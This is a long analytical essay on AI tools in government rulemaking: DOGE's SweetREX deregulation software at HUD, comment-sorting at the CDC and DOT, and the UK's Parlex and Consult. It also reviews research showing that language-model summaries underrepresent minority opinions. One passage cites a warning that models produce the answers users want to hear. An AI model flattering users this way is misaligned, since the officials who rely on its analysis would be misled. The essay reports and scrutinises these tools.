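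DOGE asked for more explanation from a reviewer who keeps a section the software recommended deleting than from one who deletes a section it recommended keeping, who needs to write only one sentence. DOGE may have had an innocent reason, since the spreadsheet already contains the software's reasons and anyone who overrules it has to supply new ones, but that applies equally to both reviewers. American courts expect an agency to give good reasons for repealing a rule as well as for adopting one, so a one-sentence explanation for a deletion might not serve the department's own interests.

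The guide also limits the reasons a reviewer can give. Ideally, she should explain why a section is essential to the department's core mission, its legal obligations or the integrity of a programme. She has no obvious way to argue that a section protects tenants' dignity if she thinks the department could manage without it. The guide doesn't encourage her to suggest a better rule either, and she can mark a section as needing a substantive rewrite only "as a last resort".

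### Value judgements in the criteria

The software judges regulations against nine criteria. Four concern whether Congress or the Constitution allows the rule, one covers rules that merely repeat a statute, and one covers rules that classify people by race. The remaining three ask whether a rule:

- imposes significant costs on private parties that "appear to outweigh public benefits";
- harms the national interest by "unjustifiably impeding" areas such as innovation or economic development;
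- places "undue burdens" on small businesses or private enterprise.

The answers to these questions depend partly on values. Suppose a rule requires landlords to test for lead paint before letting a flat to a subsidised tenant. A landlord and a tenant might agree that the test costs $300 and prevents one case of poisoning in every thousand flats, but still disagree about whether the burden is undue because they have different views of what a landlord owes a tenant. The guide describes all three criteria as matters of high-level policy, but it lists them beside the legal ones as criteria for "determining compliance", and the reviewer reads the result in a field labelled "Non Compliant". This is a clear case of depoliticisation, because the reviewer receives a value judgement presented as a legal finding.

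The guide attributes the criteria to an executive order by President Trump and to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling. The court held that judges should decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its powers, and should not defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous. The ruling concerns who interprets the law and offers no method for weighing a landlord's costs against a child's health. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that even the legal part was "infeasible" for a language model, because the ruling is recent and describes only vaguely how Congress can delegate authority. That may underrate current models, but even if a model could analyse statutes perfectly, somebody would still have to decide how much burden is too much.

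It is also unclear what the software would have weighed. DOGE's slide on the information that goes into the model lists only the statutes behind each group of regulations and each section, and the text of those statutes. It leaves out the evidence that led the department to adopt a rule and the objections the department answered. DOGE did promise to include a "basic economic impact" in the documents that the software drafts, but the software drafts them after staff have reviewed the recommendations.

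None of the nine criteria covers who gains from a rule or from its repeal, so they do little to expose rent-seeking on either side. One of the guide's examples is a regulation that imposes a penalty of three times the sugar's market value on processors who knowingly sell more than their allocation. (The rule comes from farm law, not housing, which suggests that DOGE had other departments in mind.) Limits on sales tend to keep the price of sugar up, so a processor who wrote in to defend the penalty might well be protecting his income. Making deletion the default would work against him, but it would help a landlord who wants to protect his own income by no longer testing for lead.

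### What happens to the comments

SweetREX would have handled objections from both staff and the public. DOGE told HUD that the software could analyse hundreds of thousands of comments in a few minutes and present them in "argument groupings". Staff would pick the arguments they believed "should be in the Final Rule" and get a draft by email a few minutes later.

The slides don't explain what it means to select an argument. US agencies must by law respond to significant comments, so staff might be choosing which objections deserve an answer, or they might be choosing the comments that best support the repeal. In another chart in the same papers, the software writes "responses to all", which would leave staff much less room to choose. In DOGE's workflow, however, staff go straight from selecting arguments to requesting a draft of the final rule, with no separate step for reconsidering the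 deletion. They could still edit or abandon the draft, but objections in this workflow are something to process on the way to a repeal, which comes close to the definition of obstruction.

Reviewers also recommend how much say the public should get. Under the guide, they should propose the rule and invite comments if a change might be controversial, but can recommend a direct final rule, a faster procedure for routine matters, if it is unlikely to attract serious opposition. This distinction is sensible, and American agencies made it long before AI. But a reviewer working quickly through hundreds of rows has to guess who will mind, and is most likely to overlook people the department seldom hears from.

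DOGE's time estimates make careful review look unlikely. One slide puts a lawyer's work on each section at 30 hours without AI and 1.2 hours with it. Ten of the 30 hours are for analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments, a job that would take 12 minutes with SweetREX. A lawyer who read 100,000 comments in ten hours would have about a third of a second for each, so the estimate can't describe anyone who reads them. The former Labor Department official called DOGE's assumptions "wildly incorrect" and said that the work often took weeks even on rules the department wanted to issue quickly. (FedScoop gives the claimed saving on comments as 36 hours cut to 2.4. Those figures match the 93 per cent saving that DOGE claimed overall, so they are probably totals for lawyers and policy staff across the whole process.)

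If the old process took weeks, SweetREX might save even more time than DOGE claimed. But in 12 minutes a lawyer can do little more than read the headings, so she could not check whether the software had put a tenant's complaint about fairness under "administrative costs".

### Can an elected government set the default?

Supporters of SweetREX can reply that voters chose a president who wanted fewer regulations and has pursued this openly. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reported that his administration published a plan in July 2026 to eliminate 702 federal rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion. Officials who dislike the policy have no right to veto it. DOGE also told HUD repeatedly that its policy and legal teams would make all the decisions.

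Supporters could add that the usual default isn't neutral either. A regulation normally stays in force until someone makes the effort to repeal it. This suits anyone who profits from the rule, and Olson's theory suggests that small groups with a lot to lose will defend their rules energetically. A government might reasonably require a case for keeping old rules, as legislatures do when they pass laws that expire unless renewed.

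This is a good defence of cutting regulation, and even of deleting sections by default, but a weaker one of the unequal paperwork. DOGE could have presumed that every section should go and still asked reviewers for the same explanation whether they deleted a section or kept it. A mandate to cut regulation also doesn't show that any particular rule is useless. A reviewer who knows why the department adopted a rule may be telling the government something it needs to know, even if she voted against that government.

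The promise that lawyers decide depends on whether they can check the software's work. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that some conclusions are much easier to verify than others. A lawyer can read one case and see whether a model has interpreted it correctly, but she would struggle to confirm that a rule is consistent with every relevant case. SweetREX has a similar problem, which favours deletion. If the software finds that a statute requires a section, the lawyer can look up the statute. If it finds that no statute does, which is the finding that leads to repeal, she may have to search all the law that might apply to be sure.

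Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, also warns that people tend to defer to fluent, confident text, and that models tend to produce answers that users want to hear. One of FedScoop's sources worried that DOGE's prompts would lead the model towards deregulation. Nobody outside government can easily check this. DOGE claimed to have written more than 8,000 words of prompts, but the released copy of a slide called "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" shows little more than its title and the legal exemption for withholding the rest.

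Some people who want more regulation think the same way. Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the group, argues that agencies don't need AI to find subjects for new rules, because their largest challenge is "corporate and political opposition" to finishing the rules they have already chosen. Some of that opposition is surely rent-seeking. But a tool built on this view, which made new rules the default and required four sentences from anyone who objected, would have the same flaw as SweetREX.

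### Whether HUD used SweetREX

HUD did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it had deployed SweetREX, and the department's public inventory of AI tools doesn't list the tool. FedScoop's source could not tell from the papers or the official record of federal rules whether SweetREX had affected any regulation. Skerry writes in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process* that SweetREX was still in development in August 2025.

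There are signs that the tool's analysis reached HUD staff. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes emails from late May and early June 2025 in which Scott Langmack forwarded a thread about "HUD Dereg Spreadsheets". According to the attached guide, staff had already received a spreadsheet with "the system's" analysis of their regulations. Democracy Forward infers that AI helped produce the spreadsheets, because HUD released the emails in response to a request for records about AI. If so, some staff probably had recommendations to review before the developers had finished the tool. It is unknown whether staff accepted them.

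### Sorting commenters into supporters and opponents

Other agencies have used AI more narrowly, to identify who supports a proposed rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started building such a tool in July 2023, under President Biden, after proposing new rules on importing dogs and cats. According to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) AI inventory, the team first used statistical methods to identify the comments' topics and sentiment, then used generative AI to identify each commenter's stance.

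Sentiment is the tone of a comment, while stance is the writer's position on the rule. "I have begged you for this rule for ten years, and the delay is a disgrace" has a negative sentiment but a supportive stance. Looking for stance rather than sentiment was therefore an improvement. The team could have trained an ordinary classifier on hand-labelled comments, but it would have learned the arguments about dogs and might have failed on the next rule. A general-purpose language model doesn't need new training for each subject.

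The CDC uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a rule, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, August 2026). Lee also reported that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. According to CDO Magazine, Steven Bradbury, the deputy secretary of transportation, told a conference that the department gets tens of thousands of comments on its complicated rules and needs to digest them quickly.

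A stance label removes the information an official needs in order to treat an objection as a reason. Imagine four people who write to the CDC about imported dogs:

- A vet thinks the agency has overestimated the risk of rabies.
- A family returning from abroad can't afford the tests.
- A retired man thinks the government has no business inspecting pets.
- A breeder hopes the rule will keep out cheap foreign puppies.

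The tool would record three opponents and one supporter. Among the opponents, the vet has raised a question of fact, the family has an interest, and the retired man holds a different view of what governments may do. The supporter is the breeder, who is the only likely rent-seeker. An official who read only the totals would not learn that the retired man objected on principle or that the breeder had something to gain.

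An official could still use the labels to find the opposing comments and read those first, or to notice that nearly everyone in one trade objects, although the totals are not a vote.

HHS (2024) listed the CDC project in its inventory at the stage of "Implementation and Assessment". According to the project's entry, documentation for the training and evaluation data was missing or unavailable, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model mistakes an opponent for a supporter. HHS also classified the tool as affecting neither rights nor safety. That makes sense if the tool only helps analysts organise their reading, but it would be harder to defend if officials used the results to decide which objections to take seriously. Ascher suggests that agencies could test such tools on comments from earlier rules and compare the output with what their staff found at the time. This would be useful, provided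 that the staff had not missed the same objections.

### Drafting rules with Gemini

The Department of Transportation may also use AI to write the reasons it gives its opponents. A federal rule usually begins with a long preamble in which the agency explains its decision and responds to public comments. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that more than 100 department employees had attended a demonstration the previous month of how Google's Gemini model could draft rules. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members.

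Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations, and that most of a preamble was "word salad". He asked the audience for a topic, entered some keywords and got back something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would become law.

At a later meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that staff should need no more than 20 minutes to get a draft from Gemini. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he said the department didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. "We're flooding the zone."

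Officials have some good reasons to want to write rules faster. Rules can take years, and people may die waiting for a safety regulation. Parts of many preambles are routine, and a model could draft a fuller and fairer reply to an objection than a tired lawyer who has 50 more to answer. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law professor at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try the tools, but "with a lot of skepticism".

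The remark about word salad is more worrying than the speed. If officials think a justification is only presentation, they will decide first and look for reasons afterwards, so a good objection will have no chance to change the decision. The commenter will get a polite, well-organised answer that nobody in the department worked out or perhaps even believed. Ascher's earlier article, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), argues that officials who only proofread such a draft might not satisfy the law, which forbids an agency to prejudge important questions completely. Courts have not yet tested this argument.

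Critics also attacked the quality of the drafts. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared using Gemini to having "a high school intern" write the rules. That complaint weakens as models improve, but the objection to deciding first remains, because a better model can write a more convincing justification for a decision that nobody has reconsidered. The department also has fewer people to think through its rules. By the time of ProPublica's report, it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

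The department has gone beyond demonstrating AI tools, but it is hard to tell how far. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule that was still unpublished. Two technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one dismissed the claim as marketing. Bradbury has since said that the department is using AI to make its rulemaking "faster, more effective", but that could mean anything from checking references to writing whole rules. In its AI policy of July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) promised more oversight for uses with more impact, and a public inventory of those uses.

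### Finding out what agencies do

These gaps are common. *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that lawyers have found it hard to learn why, how and when federal agencies with environmental duties use AI. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education over its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments on proposed rules (Student Defense, 2025). According to the group's *Complaint* (2025), it had requested records that would show whether and how the department used AI to analyse comments, and the department had not responded. The suit did not ask the court to strike down a rule. It is evidence of secrecy, but it doesn't prove that officials used AI.

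Other records come closer to showing that agencies used AI in this way. Democracy Forward obtained a February 2025 guide in which the General Services Administration, which provides services to other federal agencies, told them to use AI to categorise new administration documents by content and by the administration's priorities. The group also says that records from the Department of Veterans Affairs confirm it used AI to repeal internal guidance. It describes the repealed documents as insufficiently aligned with a "far-right" agenda, but this is an opponent's description and doesn't show what instructions the department gave the AI. Ascher adds that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the paperwork.

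An inventory listing shows that an agency has a tool or plans to have it, but not that anyone relies on it. SweetREX's absence from HUD's list is equally weak evidence, because the department may have dropped the tool, used it under another name or failed to report it. To find out whether such tools change how officials treat objections, a researcher would need the spreadsheets with the reviewers' answers filled in. She could then count how often staff overruled the software in each direction and check whether staff who had to write more overruled it less often.

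### Parlex and the party whips

Parlex, the British tool for searching parliamentary debates, deals with opponents who can speak for themselves and vote. Its developers' project page, *Parlex*, presents it as a way to learn how parliament might react to a policy "if it were debated tomorrow", and whether the policy will "face significant opposition". Officials can then prepare the handling strategy mentioned earlier. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the developers' more cautious account, DSIT's *Parlex*, in the government's transparency records. It describes Parlex as a starting point for research, much like a Google search, that is not meant to predict the outcome of bills, policies or elections.

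The descriptions may date from different stages of the project. When the project page was written, Parlex was still in early testing, and the only results came from interviews with three users. They took one to three minutes to research a parliamentarian and guessed that it would have taken 30 to 60 minutes without the tool. By the time of the transparency record, about 400 civil servants had registered for the pilot. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because an official can anticipate an argument without forecasting the vote.

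Parlex converts each speech and each query into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then retrieves the speeches closest to the query, and a language model (GPT-4o at the time of the record) can summarise them with links to the originals. This could help officials find objections that don't use their search terms. For example, a search for "speed limits" might return a speech about children who walk to school along a lane with no pavement.

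But closeness in meaning does not show whether an argument is good or whether the speaker will act on it. The database of debates begins in 2020, so it contains little about members who are new or rarely speak. DSIT also warns that Parlex may miss tone and the wider political context. When a loyal backbencher tells a minister that she "would welcome some reassurance", an experienced official may hear a threat to rebel, but a summary could easily describe it as mild support.

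The model can also tailor its summaries to the user's role and task. In an invented example, a rural member of parliament complains about a proposed charge on driving because the last bus in her constituency leaves at six. An official preparing the minister for a debate might get a summary saying she is likely to raise rural transport, which helps the minister handle her. An official designing the charge might instead learn that the policy assumes evening buses that her constituency doesn't have, which gives the government a reason to change the policy. DSIT's record contains no sample summaries that would show how much the user's role affects them.

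The uses DSIT lists include both kinds of work. Ministers' private offices use Parlex to prepare for debates, and parliamentary teams use it to find quotations. Teams drafting bills use it to gauge sentiment, but also for "making sure policy is representative of views". If they mean this, an opponent's speech could lead them to rewrite a clause. Public objections had no comparable role in SweetREX's workflow.

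Governments already employ people to anticipate rebellions. Le Conte doubts that Parlex adds much to what party whips and ministers' political advisers can find out, because a good whip also knows whether a rebel can be persuaded to back down. A whip can ask the rural member privately what she wants, while Parlex can find only what she has said in public. However, Le Conte was writing in January 2025 about a tool that would predict votes from past votes. The tool described in DSIT's record searches speeches and written questions, which often contain members' reasons.

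Those public reasons may be more useful for judging a policy than the whip's private knowledge of what the member would accept, because in the chamber she has to make an argument that others can examine. If the minister answers poorly, she can still vote against the bill. People who comment on an American rule can't vote on it, so they depend much more on whether an official reads their comments.

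DSIT was still evaluating Parlex when it published the record. An evaluation that measured only time saved would not show how often a bill team changed a clause after reading an opponent's speech.

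## Tests of what AI summaries do to minority views

Researchers can test whether an objection is still recognisable after software has sorted or summarised it, though whether officials act on it is hard to measure. British officials have run this test on live consultations by comparing software's labels with people's, and the software scored well. Academic researchers compared written summaries with the opinions they summarised and found that language models represent minority views less fully than common ones.

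### How Consult sorts responses

Consult, the British government's tool for analysing consultations, works in three stages, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). (The Incubator is the in-house team that built it.)

1. **Theme generation.** Software groups all the responses to a question by topic and drafts a list of themes.
2. **Sign-off.** The officials running the consultation decide which themes to use. They can add, edit or remove themes.
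3. **Theme mapping.** A language model assigns one or more of the approved themes to each response.

Officials then use a dashboard to see how often each theme came up and to read the responses behind it. DSIT has promised that officials will always review both the themes and the sorting. According to the sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), the government can't serve every team that wants the tool, and plans to roll it out fully across government in 2027.

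An objection can drop out at any stage. The software may never make it a theme, an official may merge it with something else, or the model may miss it in a particular letter. But analysts lose objections without AI too, because they usually draw up their themes from a sample, whereas Consult processes every response. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), a report on a similar British tool, quotes guidance that recommends reading 100 to 200 responses. If one person in 500 makes an argument, a random sample of 200 has about a two-thirds chance of missing it.

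### The disability benefit consultation

In 2025 the Incubator tested Consult on a consultation about reforming disability benefits. A total of 125 people checked the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses to the consultation's 17 questions, and changed any they disagreed with.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also chose) and recall (the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found).

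F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a woman writes that without her benefit she could not pay her rent, that her sister would have to give up work to care for her, and that the government has no right to change the terms for people who already depend on them. The reviewer ticks three themes, and the tool ticks only the first two. Its precision is 1, because both of its labels were right, and its recall is 2/3, because it found two of the three themes. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. The tool would also have scored 0.8 if it had missed the theme about rent and ticked the one about rights. The Incubator calculated this score for each response and averaged the scores.

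In the first of the test's two phases, two people separately reviewed each of 17,000 responses. Officials then gave more feedback on the themes, and in the second phase one person reviewed each of 70,738 responses. The Incubator also analysed responses sent through a campaign website and ran a small check after the consultation closed.

| Responses | Who was compared | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main consultation, first phase | Two reviewers | 0.710 |
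| Main consultation, second phase | Consult and one reviewer | 0.816 |
| Main consultation, check after closing | Consult and one reviewer | 0.849 |
| Campaign, first phase | Two reviewers | about 0.48 |
| Campaign, first phase | Consult and each reviewer | about 0.46 and 0.42 |
| Campaign, second phase | Consult and one reviewer | about 0.86 |

In the second phase of the main test, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73 per cent of responses. When they made changes, they added a theme almost three times as often as they removed one, so the tool's usual mistake was to miss a theme.

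The Incubator also checked whether Consult worked less well for disabled people and found no meaningful difference. The average F1 was 0.819 for people who said they had a health condition or disability and 0.815 for people who said they did not. Reviewers chose "none of the above", meaning that a response raised something outside the list, for 4.41 per cent of the first group's responses and 4.39 per cent of the second's. This is good evidence against one kind of unfairness, but it does not show what happens to unusual arguments, because people in either group may hold common or unusual views.

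### Reviewers who saw the labels first

The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, because it agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But the reviewers in both phases could see Consult's labels when they chose their own. People tend to accept plausible suggestions, which raises the tool's score.

The comparison also favours the tool because reviewers start from its labels. Suppose two reviewers each change the tool's labels on a random fifth of the responses. Each will agree with the tool on 80 per cent of responses, but they will agree with each other on only about 64 per cent, because a change by either reviewer can make their labels differ. The tool will seem more consistent with people than people are with each other, even if every change corrected a mistake.

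The Department for Transport tested the tool it built with the Alan Turing Institute in both ways. The tool scored 0.75 against people who labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels, and 0.93 against people who corrected its labels. The two tests used different consultations, so seeing the labels may explain only part of the difference. On questions where the department could also compare two people's labels, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. This gives the Incubator's conclusion some support.

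The department's results suggest that drawing up the list of themes is harder than applying it. Without human help, its tool found about 75 per cent of the themes that people had identified. In live use, where officials read a sample of responses and corrected the list, the tool had found about 90 per cent of the themes on the final list. The department therefore advises officials to spend their time on the themes and treats a formal check of the labels as optional. That seems sensible, since a model cannot assign a theme that isn't on the list.

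The results for the campaign responses are the most puzzling part of the Incubator's evaluation. These responses answered three questions, including one about how losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would affect the writer's life. In the first phase, Consult scored slightly below the agreement between two people, which was also low. In the second phase, its score nearly doubled. The Incubator regarded the results as encouraging. Officials may have greatly improved the themes between phases, or the single reviewers may have been more willing to accept the tool's labels, but the scores don't show which. This makes it risky to compare scores from different phases, as the Incubator did to reach its main result of 0.816 against 0.710.

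### Themes below 5 per cent

The Incubator thought officials usually need to know which themes are most common more than the exact counts, so it checked whether the reviewers' changes altered their ranking. The ranking hardly changed. Themes moved by half a place on average, and only 4 out of 140 moved by more than two places.

This check left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the responses to a question. The Incubator had a fair statistical reason, since a handful of responses can move a rare theme several places. But the result is reassuring only about common themes. On a question with 4,000 responses, the check would leave out an argument made by 190 people.

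Reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.5 per cent of responses in the second phase, or about 3,200. The Incubator reasonably took this as a sign that the list had missed no common theme. For minority views, the content of those responses matters more. They might have been unrelated remarks, or a few dozen serious arguments that several people had each reached independently. Consult did not have the "none of the above" option, so it could not have flagged these responses without the reviewers.

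Ranking themes by frequency also assumes that common themes matter most. The Department for Transport cautions that the most common theme should not necessarily influence the decision most. As Olson's theory suggests, an organised group can easily push its theme above 5 per cent, but a pharmacist who has noticed a flaw in the rules probably can't.

### Responses marked "no reason given"

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test of Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult had an average F1 score of 0.76, and reviewers left its labels unchanged for 60 per cent of responses.

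In this test, both Consult and the reviewers could label a response "other" if its reason wasn't on the list, or "no reason given". Consult used "other" 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. When reviewers added "other", they removed "no reason given" about a third of the time. Consult had apparently recorded some people as giving no reason when they had given one. An official who relied on those labels would have counted these people as opponents or supporters without a reason, and would have had no cause to read their responses.

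The reviewers told the researchers that they had sometimes used "other" by mistake, either for a response that was merely negative or because they had overlooked a theme on the list. They also said that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list. So the tool had found many of the unusual arguments, but the software and the officials dropped them when they cut the list to a manageable length. Several reviewers wished they had changed the tool's suggestions less.

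But officials also improved the list by splitting a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they knew they would have to make decisions about each. The researchers suggest keeping more of the long list and trying it on a sample of responses before anyone signs it off. Officials could then see which arguments have no theme while they can still add one.

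### Unusual opinions in written summaries

Consult produces labels and counts. A minister is more likely to read a page of prose, and somebody, or some model, has to decide what goes into it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a large test of how well language models write such summaries. (The models had to report what people thought, which is a different task from writing a statement that a whole group could endorse.)

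The researchers collected 3,000 opinions by asking 300 Americans to answer each of ten questions, on subjects such as health insurance, refugees and tipping. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary of other people's opinions, including how well it represented their own. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, which they then used to score summaries by 18 language models. Average scores rose as the language models received more opinions, but levelled off at about 100, while consultations often attract thousands.

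To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

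People can be wrong about whether their opinion is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find the tenth of opinions that least resembled others with the same stance or topic. The average gap for these opinions was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. Across all ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036 for unusual opinions and 0.001 for random groups. The two methods picked out largely different people. One person said that more data was needed on tariffs, a common opinion, but felt alone in holding it. Another thought that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and did not think this opinion was unusual.

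These gaps are consistent but not very large. The scoring model's 0-to-1 scale covers eight points on the scale that the raters' answers were converted to. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two-thirds of a point on the raters' five-point scale, and a gap of 0.036 is less than a third of a point.

The scoring model's accuracy is also in some doubt. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48, though this was far better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges. It may have seen few unusual opinions in training, and so might give them low scores even when a person would recognise them in the summary. The random groups do not rule this out, because they contain mostly ordinary opinions.

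A summary has to leave things out. One participant used AI to help brew kombucha, and an official writing about how AI has changed people's lives can safely omit that. The shopkeeper's complaint about a blind junction might be just as unusual among 1,000 letters about speed limits, but the council would need to hear it. DeliberationBank measures how unusual an opinion is but doesn't measure whether it contains a reason to change the plan.

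### Speakers in the middle of a debate

A speaker in parliament has a stronger claim than a survey respondent to be named in a summary. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's issues, positions, arguments and proposals from the summary alone. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech, so a speaker scored badly if the summary left her out or attributed her argument to someone else.

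The summaries often represented speakers in the middle of a debate poorly. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers made no significant difference to the pattern. Breaking up the task helped more. A model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, then summarised all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals, and finally combined the results. The figures below are calculated from the equations the researchers fitted to their results.

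| Model | Method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Several steps | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | One step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | Several steps | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | One step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | Several steps | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the stepwise method cut the gap between the first speaker and the middle one from 0.28 to 0.12, partly because the first speaker's score fell. GPT-5 treated speakers fairly evenly even without the method, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

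Breaking up the task did not remove the other biases. The models summarised speakers of less widely used languages less accurately, even when working from official English translations. The Claude models, and Phi-4 once it used the stepwise method, also gave fuller accounts of speeches from left-of-centre parties, mainly by leaving less out. There was little sign that they distorted what the other parties had said. Readers will find such omissions hard to notice, because every sentence in the summary may be accurate.

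DeliberationBank looked for a similar effect of order with two models and found no consistent pattern. The difference may lie in the material. If a model skips the five-hundredth comment on tariffs, somebody else has probably made the same point, so the summary will still seem to represent the person it skipped. When a member of parliament makes an argument that nobody else makes, a summary that skips her loses the argument too.

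### Deciding what people think before writing it down

A related remedy is to work out what people think in a separate step, before putting it into words. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews. A model first recorded whether each critic liked or disliked aspects of the film such as the plot and the pacing. A formula then found the overall description that differed as little as possible from the critics' views taken together. Finally, a language model turned this description into a paragraph.

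The researchers compared this with a method in which the model combined all the reviews as it wrote. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the results out of ten. For Llama 3B, a small model, coverage of the critics' opinions rose from 1.45 to 6.89, and the score for showing where critics disagreed rose from 1.18 to 6.42. For GPT-5, coverage barely changed, from 7.03 to 6.88, and the score for showing disagreement fell from 6.66 to 5.13. The method made weak models much more reliable, but it seems to have left out some disagreement that a strong model would otherwise have included.

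A simple example suggests how a summary can omit a minority view. If seven critics like the plot and three don't, "good plot" contradicts three critics and "bad plot" contradicts seven. A formula that only adds up disagreements will select "good plot", so the three critics' view will be left out before the model starts writing. An official who used such a method would need to keep a record of how many people disagreed and why.

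Policy objections are also harder than film reviews to break into parts. Nearly every film has a plot and a pace, so the researchers could fix the list of aspects in advance. The Welsh consultation's list of reasons left out the objection that councils should decide. A system that recorded only what effects each writer expected from a 20 mph limit would leave it out too.

*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method in which software classifies the opinions and then draws a sample from every group, so that the largest group does not fill the summary. The model has less text to process, and the researchers report better balance than with ordinary summaries. The method should help any minority that the classification recognises, but it helps much less when the software puts someone's argument in the wrong group.

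### Why the results seem to disagree

A tool can do very well in the government evaluations and badly on DeliberationBank because they measure different things. The Incubator tested whether a tool assigned the same listed themes to a response as a reviewer did. DeliberationBank tested whether a written summary reflected each person's opinion.

Suppose 1,000 people respond to a plan to change a disability benefit. All of them say they would lose money, and 20 add that the new assessment form contradicts another rule, so that nobody with epilepsy could qualify. A tool correctly labels every complaint about money but misses every one about the form. Its F1 score is 1 for 980 responses and 0.67 for the other 20, where it finds one of two themes. The average is 0.993, which looks almost perfect, but the minister has not learned about the one problem she could easily fix. A researcher who compared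 the scores for those 20 responses with the rest would see the failure.

The average would be more useful if evaluators also published the scores for rare themes. They could add invented letters with unusual arguments to a real consultation and check whether each argument disappeared from the long list, the final list, the labels or the written summary. The same test would work for the argument groupings that DOGE promised SweetREX would produce.

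None of these measures covers the opposite error of giving a false claim or self-interest more respect than it deserves. If a letter says that the government is abolishing a benefit when it is only changing the rules, the tool gets full marks for assigning the same theme as the reviewer, even if neither identifies the mistake. DeliberationBank's measure could even reward the error, because someone who believes a false claim will probably feel better represented by a summary that repeats it. If many people believed the claim, a good summary would include it and say that it was false.

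### Newer models

The models in the DeliberationBank, parliamentary and film-review tests date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, still say that representing minority views faithfully is an unsolved problem. But they rely partly on DeliberationBank, so their paper is weak evidence about the latest models.

*DOCKET* (2026) tested language models on a different task, writing comments on proposed American rules on behalf of groups such as companies, unions and individuals. Fewer than 1 per cent of the models' claims drew on experience, and about 60 per cent concerned procedure, compared with 16 per cent of people's. These figures suggest that an agency can't make up for a group's silence by asking a model what the group's members would have said, though they don't measure how well the models would summarise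 real comments.

In the most relevant recent test, *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. All four models told supporters from opponents with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy, but they were much worse at identifying the main argument. Choosing from 17 categories drawn up by experts, Gemini matched the researchers' labels 70 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 63 per cent, and the weakest model, Mistral Medium, 41 per cent.

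This is a harsh test, because many comments contain several arguments and the models had to pick one. The researchers don't regard every mismatch as a mistake, and their results come from a single rule. But models that were about equally good at recognising support and opposition organised the same comments very differently. All four models agreed on the main argument in only 1.4 per cent of comments without the experts' list, and in 30 per cent with it.

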